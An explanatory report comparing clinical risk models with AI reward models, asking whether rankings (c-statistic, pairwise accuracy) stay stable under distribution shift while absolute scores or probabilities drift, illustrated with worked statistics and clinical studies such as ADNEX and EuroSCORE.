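# Whether reward model rankings stay stable under distribution shift when absolute scores drift: a comparison with clinical risk models

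## What do discrimination and calibration measure, and what is a reward model?

Clinical risk models and reward models both summarize a case as one number. A clinical risk model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of an operation. A reward model takes a prompt (the text a user gives to an AI language model) and one response, and returns a score for how good the response is. Doctors use the probabilities to decide on treatment. AI developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, or to train the language model to write better ones. Both kinds of model are eventually used on cases unlike those in their training data. When a risk model is used in a new hospital, it often still ranks patients well even though its probabilities have become too high or too low. Reward models may or may not keep ranking responses well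 when their scores drift.

### Clinical risk models

Suppose a woman is about to have surgery for an ovarian tumour. She needs a more extensive operation if the tumour is malignant, but her surgeons do not yet know whether it is. ADNEX, a risk model developed on data from 5,909 patients, estimates an 8% probability of malignancy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as a common threshold for the extensive operation. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a malignant tumour. Her estimated risk is below 10%, so she has the smaller operation.

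The 8% could be wrong in two ways. It might rank her below women with benign tumours although hers is malignant, or it might rank her correctly among the other patients but still be too low.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, giving higher probabilities to those with the outcome than to those without it. The usual measure is the c-statistic. Among all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so many papers call it the AUC or AUROC. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, 434 of them with malignant tumours, its c-statistic was 0.91. The patient with the malignant tumour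 therefore had the higher predicted risk in roughly nine out of ten of the about 200,000 possible pairs.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, treats a prediction of 10% as right if about 10% of such patients die. Statisticians first check whether the average predicted risk matches the overall rate of the outcome, which they call calibration-in-the-large. ADNEX failed this check because its probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, when there were actually 434.

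The same error has a second expression that is easier to apply to a single patient. Write logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and fit the equation

logit(observed probability) = a + b × logit(predicted probability).

The calibration intercept is the fitted value of a when b is held at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so correcting for it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about 2.2. If that correction holds for the woman with the 8% prediction, her risk is nearer 16%, and by the 10% rule she should have had the extensive operation.

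A model can also get the average risk right but the spread of risks wrong. The calibration slope measures the spread. It is the value of b when b is estimated freely from the data, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to the target. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse case, a model of coronary artery disease from 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme.

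Intercept and slope can both look fine even when predictions are wrong somewhere in the middle of the range. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a cruder measure that detects such errors. It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case in which calibration worsened but discrimination did not. Over six years at an Australian emergency department, a model's ECE averaged 0.047, compared with 0.012 on its original data, while its c-statistic went from 0.860 to 0.875.

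Five invented patients show how that can happen.

| Patient | Complication? | Predicted risk | Half that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 70% | 35% |
| B | no | 50% | 25% |
| C | yes | 40% | 20% |
| D | no | 30% | 15% |
| E | no | 10% | 5% |

Two patients had the complication and three did not, which makes six pairs. A ranks above B, D and E. C ranks above D and E but below B. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the c-statistic is 0.83. The predicted risks add up to 2.0 complications, and two occurred.

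Now halve every risk. The order of the patients is the same, the same five pairs are right, and the c-statistic is still 0.83. But the predictions now add up to 1.0 complication, half of what happened. A doctor who intervenes at 30% or above would have treated A, B, C and D on the original numbers. On the halved numbers the doctor treats only A, and C's complication comes as a surprise. (Five patients are of course far too few to judge calibration in practice; one suggested minimum for drawing a calibration curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.)

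Models that discriminate about equally well can differ in calibration. Among two million patients in the United Kingdom, two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that, at the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

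### Reward models

A risk model learns from outcomes, such as whether a tumour was malignant, while a reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. The usual training method uses only which response the rater preferred, not a score for either. Expert raters, other AI systems or automatic checkers can also supply these preference labels.

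To build a reward model, developers commonly take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

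P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this kind of training is logistic regression on score differences, so reward models are statistically fairly similar to the many clinical models that use logistic regression on patient data.

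One of the two main ways developers use a reward model's score is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model. Here researchers call it the policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process can carry the policy far from where it began, into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually keep a copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and maximise

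average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of ln(probability under the policy / probability under the reference policy) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The number τ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

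### Accuracy and calibration for pairs of responses

The counterpart of the c-statistic is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports a stricter measure, best-of-N accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the preferred response outscores every alternative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right response against three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing yields only 25% on those prompts.

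The c-statistic compares any patient who had the outcome with any patient who did not, whereas pairwise accuracy compares only responses to the same prompt. Pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't test whether a good answer to one prompt outscores a bad answer to another, and a reward model could reach 100% even if its scores were not comparable across prompts. This accuracy also depends on who picked the pairs and how hard they are. Leading models on an older benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the one that Malik and colleagues built, partly because its prompts are harder and partly because guessing produces a lower score.

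Pairwise calibration measures whether the size of the score gap between two responses matches how often raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If a reward model gives a gap of 1.1 on each of 100 pairs, raters should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 75 of them. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures this with expected calibration error (ECE). It defines confidence as the probability that the gap implies for the higher-scoring response, sorts the pairs into ten bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed to match.

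As with the five patients, calibration can change here while the order stays the same. Suppose raters agree with the reward model on 75 of those 100 pairs. Doubling all its scores raises every gap to 2.2 and every confidence to 90%. The order and the 75% accuracy don't change, but the ECE rises from zero to 15 percentage points. In clinical terms, the calibration slope is wrong. The calibration intercept has no equivalent in pairwise data, because adding the same amount to every score leaves every gap unchanged.

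Malik and colleagues test the size of gaps differently, using prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among correct ones. Pairwise accuracy alone would not detect a strong preference for "red" over "green".

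### Distribution shift

Distribution shift means that people use a model on data that differ from its training data. In medicine, one common form is a change in which patients are scored. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, call this case-mix shift and define it as a change in the distribution of the predictors, P(X), while the probability of the outcome given the predictors, P(Y|X), stays the same. Their example is a model built on adults and then applied to children. P(Y|X) can also change. If surgeons adopt a safer technique, a patient of a given age and illness has a lower risk of dying than before, but the old model still predicts the higher risk.

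For a reward model, X is the prompt with its responses and Y is the rater's preference. New topics, new languages or a new language model writing the responses change X. New raters or new rating instructions change how Y depends on X. These two kinds of change are hard to separate in experiments that move a reward model from one preference dataset to another. Among the datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for instance, one has raters choose the safer of two responses and another applies several criteria of responsible AI, but the prompts and response styles also differ. A fall in accuracy between two such datasets therefore can't be attributed to a single cause. LeVine and colleagues avoid this problem by translating only the prompts, or only the responses, of one English dataset into other languages.

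Optimising a policy against a reward model can also cause distribution shift. Liu and colleagues note that as training raises the scores, the policy can come to favour responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and good accuracy on the original data does not guarantee good accuracy on these responses. By contrast, nobody selects patients to maximise the probabilities that ADNEX predicts.

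When conditions change, a clinical risk model's rankings often remain reliable even if its absolute scores do not. The same may be true of a reward model when prompts, responses or raters change, but two differences could make the comparison misleading. No observed outcome determines what the absolute level of a reward score should be, and optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores.

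## Why can a clinical model lose calibration and still rank patients well?

The c-statistic compares patients who had the outcome with patients who did not, so it depends on how the predictors are distributed within each group, P(X|Y). Calibration depends on the probability of the outcome given the predictors, P(Y|X). A change in the population can alter one of these distributions without changing the other.

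*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) derives two theorems from this difference, one about discrimination and one about calibration. They cover two of the four kinds of change in this table.

| What changes | What stays the same | Ranking | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the outcome is | What patients with and without the outcome look like | Same order, same c-statistic | Too high or too low for everyone |
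| Baseline risk | The mix of patients and the weight of each predictor | Same order, nearly the same c-statistic | Too high or too low for everyone |
| The mix of patients | Risk given the predictors | Same order, but the c-statistic can rise or fall | Still right |
| The weights of the predictors | Possibly nothing | The right order can change | Wrong, often too extreme or not extreme enough |

### The outcome becomes more or less common

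When a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms and test results as before, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that label shift arises even more often because a rare disease is over-represented in the training data, for example when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) say in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that many developers over-represent rare diseases on purpose.

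Van Amsterdam proves that label shift leaves the c-statistic unchanged. At any threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whose prediction lies above it. Under label shift, the predictors of these patients have the same distribution as before. The model is a fixed function of the predictors, so the distribution of predictions, and therefore sensitivity, also stays the same. The same reasoning applies to specificity, the share of patients without the disease whose prediction is at or below the threshold. Every point on the ROC curve therefore stays where it was, and so does the area under the curve, which is the c-statistic. The theorem also requires both populations to contain some patients with the disease and some without. The proof does not use calibration, so the theorem holds even for poorly calibrated models.

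Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorem with a simulated diagnostic test. The test result x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 in people without the disease and 1 in people with it. The disease affects 20% of people in a screening programme, a third of those who see a general practitioner and 50% of those in a hospital.

For a predictor like this one, with the same spread in both groups, Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the c-statistic as

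c = Φ(σβ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation within each group and β is the increase in log-odds for each unit of x. Here σ and β are both 1, so c is about 0.76. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, and the c-statistic is 0.76 in all three settings.

The probability of disease does depend on prevalence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease at x = odds of disease in the whole population × e^(x − 0.5).

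The last factor is how many times more likely the result x is in a person with the disease than in a person without it. At x = 0.5, halfway between the two means, the factor is 1, so the result is no evidence either way and the patient's risk equals the prevalence.

| Test result x | Risk in screening | Risk at the general practitioner | Risk in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8% | 16% | 27% |
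| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 65% | 79% | 88% |

A model built in the screening programme gives the risks in the second column wherever doctors use it. In the hospital, it predicts a 20% risk for a patient with x = 0.5, whose true risk is 50%. A doctor who orders scans at a predicted risk of 30% or above would not order one for this patient. But risk rises down every column, so the model still ranks the patients correctly.

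In both the screening programme and the hospital, flagging everyone with a result above 0.5 catches 69% of the people with the disease and 31% of those without it. But the share of flagged people who have the disease is 36% in the screening programme and 69% in the hospital.

If the new prevalence is known, correcting the probabilities is easy. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula, which banks also use to update estimates of loan defaults. In terms of odds it is

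new odds = old odds × (odds of the outcome in the new population / odds in the old one).

Going from 20% to 50% prevalence raises the population's odds from 0.25 to 1, so the correction multiplies each patient's odds by 4. The prediction of 20% correctly becomes 50%. Multiplying all the odds by the same number cannot change which patient has the higher predicted risk, so the c-statistic stays the same.

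The formula is correct only under label shift. In an example from Tasche, the prevalence of the outcome rises from 1% to 5%, but the scores in the new population have a distribution that label shift could not produce. The corrected probabilities average 6%, which is higher than the actual prevalence of 5%.

### Baseline risk changes for everyone

Sometimes the mix of patients stays the same but each patient's risk rises or falls. A better surgical technique, for example, could lower it. In a logistic model, the log-odds of the outcome are a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors, and this kind of shift changes only the constant. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a shift by adding 0.9 to the constant, which multiplies every patient's odds by about 2.5 and raises the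 share of patients with the outcome from about 10% to about 20%.

As with label shift, the probabilities are off by a constant factor on the odds scale, and the model still ranks the patients correctly. But the predictor values of patients with the outcome are no longer distributed exactly as before, so van Amsterdam's theorem does not strictly apply and the c-statistic can move slightly. In an example from *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021), the log-odds equal a single predictor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across all patients, and the c-statistic is 0.740. Subtracting the same large number from everyone's log-odds, so that the outcome becomes very rare, raises the c-statistic only to about 0.76.

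Intensive care in southern Poland seems to have changed in roughly this way. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to admissions up to November 2016. On later admissions, the model had a c-statistic of 0.795 but predicted 44.4% mortality, whereas 40.5% of the patients died.

A model keeps patients in the right order whenever their new risk is an increasing function of their old one. Sadatsafavi and colleagues made 15 sets of predictions from one set of true risks, 14 of them distorted. Some distortions made the predicted risks too high on average, some made them too extreme or not extreme enough, and some did both. All of the distortions were increasing functions, so the c-statistic was 0.740 every time. Tasche warns, however, that when a population changes, a strictly increasing link between old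 and new risks is a strong assumption and may hold less often than one would hope.

### The mix of patients changes

In a case-mix shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same predictor values have the same risk wherever they are treated. Formally, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Van Amsterdam proved that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under such a shift.

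The proof starts from the model's error at each value of the predictors,

ξ(x) = |predicted risk at x − true risk at x|.

Overall miscalibration is the average of ξ(x) over the patients. Perfect calibration here means that ξ(x) is zero for every kind of patient in the original population. Neither the model nor the true risk at x has changed, so ξ(x) is still zero for each of those kinds. If the new population contains no other kinds, its overall miscalibration is also zero, however many patients of each kind there are.

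The c-statistic does not have this protection. Suppose a model gives the correct risk to each of 200 patients, 100 with a risk of 10% and 100 with a risk of 90%. On average, 10 patients in the low-risk group and 90 in the high-risk group have the outcome. Pairing each of these 100 patients with each of the 100 without the outcome gives 10,000 pairs. The patient with the outcome has the higher prediction in 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs and the lower one in 10 × 10 = 100. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, which count as half by convention, so the c-statistic is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

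The same model is then used in a clinic where 100 patients have a risk of 40% and 100 have a risk of 60%. Its predictions are again exactly right, but only 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs are in the right order, while 40 × 40 = 1,600 are in the wrong order and 4,800 are ties. The c-statistic is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

Nothing about the model got worse between the two places. The second clinic simply has no patients who are nearly certain to have the outcome or nearly certain to avoid it, and those patients make easy pairs. For any perfectly calibrated model,

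c = 0.5 + D / (4m(1 − m)),

where m is the average risk and D is the average gap between the risks of two patients picked at random. In both clinics m is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. D is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

Van Amsterdam also simulates a prognostic model, with risks that vary continuously. The general practice and the hospital have the same average risk, one in three, but the hospital's patients are more alike. A perfectly calibrated model has a c-statistic of about 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. In the example by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, halving the standard deviation of the predictor lowers the c-statistic from 0.740 to 0.641, but the model stays calibrated. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg start with a stronger predictor in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016). Reducing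 its standard deviation by a quarter lowers the c-statistic from 0.92 to 0.88. A more varied population raises the c-statistic, so a model can discriminate better in a new place than where its developers built it.

A model's c-statistic can fall in new data partly because the new patients are more similar to one another, so a lower value is not by itself a sign that the model has failed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models on data from clinical trials. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trial data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trials having more similar patients, and the rest needs a different explanation.

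### The weights of the predictors change

One explanation is that the link between a predictor and the outcome has become stronger or weaker. If a new treatment works especially well for patients in shock, shock adds less to the risk of death than it used to.

Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −2 and adds 2 for shock and 1.5 for kidney failure (these numbers are invented). It predicts a risk of 50% for a patient with shock alone and 38% for a patient with kidney failure alone. The new treatment then halves the true weight of shock. The patient in shock now has a true risk of 27%, below that of the patient with kidney failure, but the model still ranks the patient in shock higher. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number can't fix this, because it leaves the order unchanged.

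With a single predictor, the order can't go wrong in this way unless the weight changes sign. But the c-statistic still falls when the weight shrinks, because the outcome then depends less on the predictor and more on chance. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues halved the weight of their predictor and left the patients unchanged, the c-statistic dropped from 0.740 to 0.641. Making the patients more alike lowered it to the same value but left the predicted risks correct. Halving the weight made the predicted risks too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5.

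To tell the two cases apart, researchers can calculate the c-statistic that the model would have in the new population if its predictions were right. They simulate each new patient's outcome, using the predicted risk as the probability, and compute the c-statistic from the simulated outcomes. When the patients are more alike, this expected value drops to 0.641 along with the observed one. When the predictor is weaker, the expected value stays at 0.740, and the gap between it and the observed value reveals the problem. A change in baseline risk barely affects this comparison, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues also check that the average prediction matches the overall rate of the outcome.

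Changes in the weights and in the mix of patients can also offset each other, leaving the c-statistic unchanged. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a population in which the predictor's true weight was 2 instead of the original 3, but its standard deviation was 1.5 times as large. The c-statistic was 0.92 in both populations. Correcting the model's weight would not have changed this, because any positive weight on a single predictor ranks patients in the same order. But the model's own predictions implied a c-statistic of 0.96 and were much too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.67. A published test for differences between populations, which relies on the c-statistic, flagged only 1% to 3% of these samples, compared with 18% to 39% of samples where the patients were merely more alike and the model was still correct.

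Correcting the average risk does not fully restore calibration after a change like this. Elayan and colleagues built models in a population where one predictor had a weight of 0.9 and applied them to one where its weight was 0.5. They then tested two corrections, neither of which changes how a model ranks patients. Refitting only the constant corrected the average risk but left a median calibration slope of 0.75. Refitting the slope as well gave good calibration overall, though results varied more between samples.

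### Diagnosis, prognosis and the limits of the theorems

Van Amsterdam uses an argument about causes to work out which kind of change doctors should expect. He assumes that when patients differ between two places, the causes differ in how often they occur but produce their effects in the same way.

A diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects. A stroke produces signs on a brain scan, and a higher proportion of patients have strokes at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital. If a stroke looks the same on a scan in both places, the difference is label shift, and a diagnostic model keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. A prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes. Age and diabetes raise the risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and a higher proportion of patients have diabetes at a diabetes clinic than at a general practice. If patients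 of the same age and diabetes status have the same risk in both places, only the mix of patients differs, and a prognostic model keeps its calibration while its discrimination may go up or down.

Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking leads to both. If one place has more smokers than another, both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can change, and neither theorem applies.

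Real models rarely fit one type. A diagnostic model may well include age, which contributes to many diseases but isn't a symptom of them. The disease may also look different in different places, for instance if hospital patients are sicker than patients with the same diagnosis elsewhere. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that populations with very different rates of an outcome may also differ in case mix. Some evidence suggests that this affects discrimination. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review of 23 meta-analyses found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about one in three. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence, which is small between similar hospitals but could matter between a screening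 programme and a specialist centre.

The theorem on calibration requires a stronger assumption than the one on discrimination, namely that the model is right for every combination of predictors. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this unrealistic in practice. Being right on average among patients with the same prediction is not enough. Suppose half of a practice's 60-year-old patients have diabetes and a 15% risk of a heart attack, and the other half have no diabetes and a 5% risk. A model that ignores diabetes predicts 10% for all of them and looks perfectly calibrated. In a diabetes clinic, it would still predict 10% for every 60-year-old, although their risk is 15%.

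The theorem also fails if the new population includes kinds of patients that the old one did not, such as children when the developers had data only on adults. A model that is too simple can fail under a smaller shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* illustrates this with a curved relationship between predictor and outcome. A flexible curve fitted to the old data also works on the new data, but a straight line may need refitting with more weight on the old cases that resemble the new ones.

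Van Amsterdam concludes from his theorems that if a model's discrimination and calibration both hold up in a new place, the two populations may have been too similar to test it. He considers it better evidence of robustness when one measure changes and the other does not. A simulation by Nieboer and colleagues is a counterexample. The c-statistic stayed at 0.92 and the calibration changed, as van Amsterdam would expect of a robust diagnostic model, but the model's weight for its only predictor was 50% too large. Van Amsterdam's rule works only if there are other reasons to believe that the weights have not changed.

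Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or time. According to van Amsterdam, this should happen to diagnostic models, while prognostic models should lose more discrimination than calibration if only the mix of patients changes. But the Polish model of deaths in intensive care, which was prognostic, lost its calibration and still ranked patients well. Something other than the mix of recorded characteristics must have changed, most likely the baseline risk. Predicting whether a model's ranking or its probabilities will hold up better therefore requires knowing how the population has changed.

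## Does ranking outlast calibration in clinical practice?

Several research groups have kept a model unchanged and tested it on new patients year after year. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, did this with records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, comparing seven models of a patient's risk of acute kidney injury during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, and others were machine-learning models such as random forests and neural networks. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the models were trained on admissions in 2003 and the tests ran until 2012.

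Van Calster and colleagues also describe the record of EuroSCORE, a European model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 380,000 people who answered a US health survey in 2016 to estimate the probability that a person has lost six or more teeth. They then applied it, unchanged, to new rounds of the survey until 2024.

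| Model | c-statistic | Share of people with the outcome | Observed cases as a share of predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, 2003–2012 | About 0.75 throughout | 7.7%, falling to 6.2% | Fell over time |
| EuroSCORE, 2001–2011 | Between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline | 4.1%, falling to 2.8% | 73%, falling to 37% |
| Tooth loss, 2016–2024 | 0.864, falling to 0.850 | 20.2%, falling to 16.3% | 101%, falling to 79% |

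The c-statistics hardly changed, but the predictions became much too high. Over eight years, the tooth-loss model's c-statistic lost about 4% of its initial 0.364 margin over guessing, while the model went from predicting the right number of cases to predicting 27% too many.

The outcome became rarer in all three studies. Davis found that over-prediction grew as event rates declined. Similarly, the tooth-loss model still predicted severe tooth loss for about 21% of people in 2024, close to the rate in 2016.

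Davis's seven kidney-injury models all kept their discrimination on the same patients, but their calibration drifted by different amounts, so falling rates do not fully explain the drift. The random forest and the neural network drifted less than the regressions. The models' calibration diverged around the time the links between predictors and kidney injury changed. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

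How researchers measure an outcome can also shift the level. Lam and colleagues tested their 2016 model on a second US survey, from 2015 to 2018, in which examiners counted people's teeth instead of asking about them. The c-statistic was 0.868, slightly higher than in the original survey. But 35% more people had severe tooth loss than the model predicted, so here it erred in the opposite direction. The two surveys also sample people differently, which may account for part of the gap.

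Drifting probabilities do not always lead to worse decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals on patients from later years, including the COVID-19 pandemic. The c-statistic did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, still did not change significantly at the thresholds that mattered to doctors.

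### Drift in the level and drift in the weights

If some predictors become stronger or weaker over time, a model's ranking should get worse as well as its probabilities. The Silesian registry, the source of the Polish intensive care data, is good for testing this because its definitions of patient characteristics stayed the same from 2010 to 2020. Liberski and colleagues divided its 25,344 admissions into five equal groups by date and examined 48 characteristics one at a time. The link with death in intensive care changed for 22 of them. Cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 2.6 in the earliest group and by 4.0 in the latest. Patients with cancer had almost the same odds of death as other patients in the earliest group, but about half the odds in the latest.

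Liberski and colleagues then combined 37 characteristics in one model. They fitted it to the first group and tested it on the second, refitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on to the fifth. The c-statistics on the four unseen groups were 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795. The calibration slopes lay between 0.99 and 1.19, so the weights as a whole still worked. But the level of predicted risk drifted, and in the last group the predicted odds of death had to be multiplied by about 0.82 to match the observed deaths.

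The ranking did not get worse even though so many links changed. Part of the explanation is that the registry's patients came from a changing set of hospitals. The number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15, and a regional cancer unit began to supply more of the patients. After Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the unit, only 12 characteristics showed a significant change, and the change for cancer disappeared. But 15 of the 37 weights in the combined model also changed over time. They suggest that these changes partly cancelled out, so the total score was more stable than its parts.

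Their test was fairly easy, however. They refitted the model before each test, so it never had to predict more than about three years ahead. The results therefore do not show how well a model from 2010 would have ranked patients in 2020.

### Why EuroSCORE lost its calibration

EuroSCORE is a prognostic model. By van Amsterdam's theorem, a well-calibrated prognostic model should stay calibrated if only the mix of patients changes. In Britain and Ireland, patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, and the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. If patients with the same characteristics had kept the same risk, the death rate would have risen by about a third, but it fell by about a third, from 4.1% to 2.8%. The actual risk of death for patients with a given score roughly halved in ten years.

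So P(Y|X), the risk given the predictors, had changed, and the theorem no longer applied. The main reason was probably better care. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that the death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year of the study, although their average EuroSCORE remained high. It attributes the fall to better anaesthetic care and better management around the time of the operation, and suggests that patients may also have become fitter for their age. That would be a change in the mix of patients, but one that age does not capture, so a model that relies on age would still overestimate their risk.

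Van Calster and colleagues note that surgeons may also have become more willing to operate as results improved. If so, better care both lowered each patient's risk and led to surgery on riskier patients. Van Amsterdam's theorems do not cover cases where both changes happen together.

The ranking probably stayed stable because better care lowered the odds of death by a similar factor for most kinds of patients. EuroSCORE's steady c-statistic fits this explanation, though it does not prove that every group benefited equally.

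EuroSCORE already predicted too many deaths in 2001, two years after its introduction. Models can be out of date from the start. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) that if an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years will match the middle of the period, not the end. The same holds when the outcome becomes rarer.

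A new version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* puts the model's c-statistic in recent studies at about 0.8, much the same as in a review of 22 studies two years after the model's release. But the predicted risks have needed adjusting again. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate them for today's patients.

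### Models whose ranking got worse

Most of these studies followed a model over time within one country or region. When a model is used somewhere new, its ranking often holds up less well. For the 104 cardiovascular models tested on clinical trial data, the median c-statistic lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. The loss was still about 30% after adjustment for trial patients being more alike.

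Both ranking and calibration varied widely across groups of patients for a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of the model on 24 groups from 16 countries. Its average c-statistic was 0.77, but the researchers estimated that in a new group it could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Observed deaths averaged 65% of predicted deaths, with a plausible range from 23% to 189%. A hospital that adopted this model could not have relied on its probabilities or assumed that it would rank patients well.

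Results for kidney injury are mixed too. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review in which discrimination dropped when researchers tested models on outside data. It also describes an intensive care model whose c-statistic stayed above 0.80 in both later patients and patients from other places.

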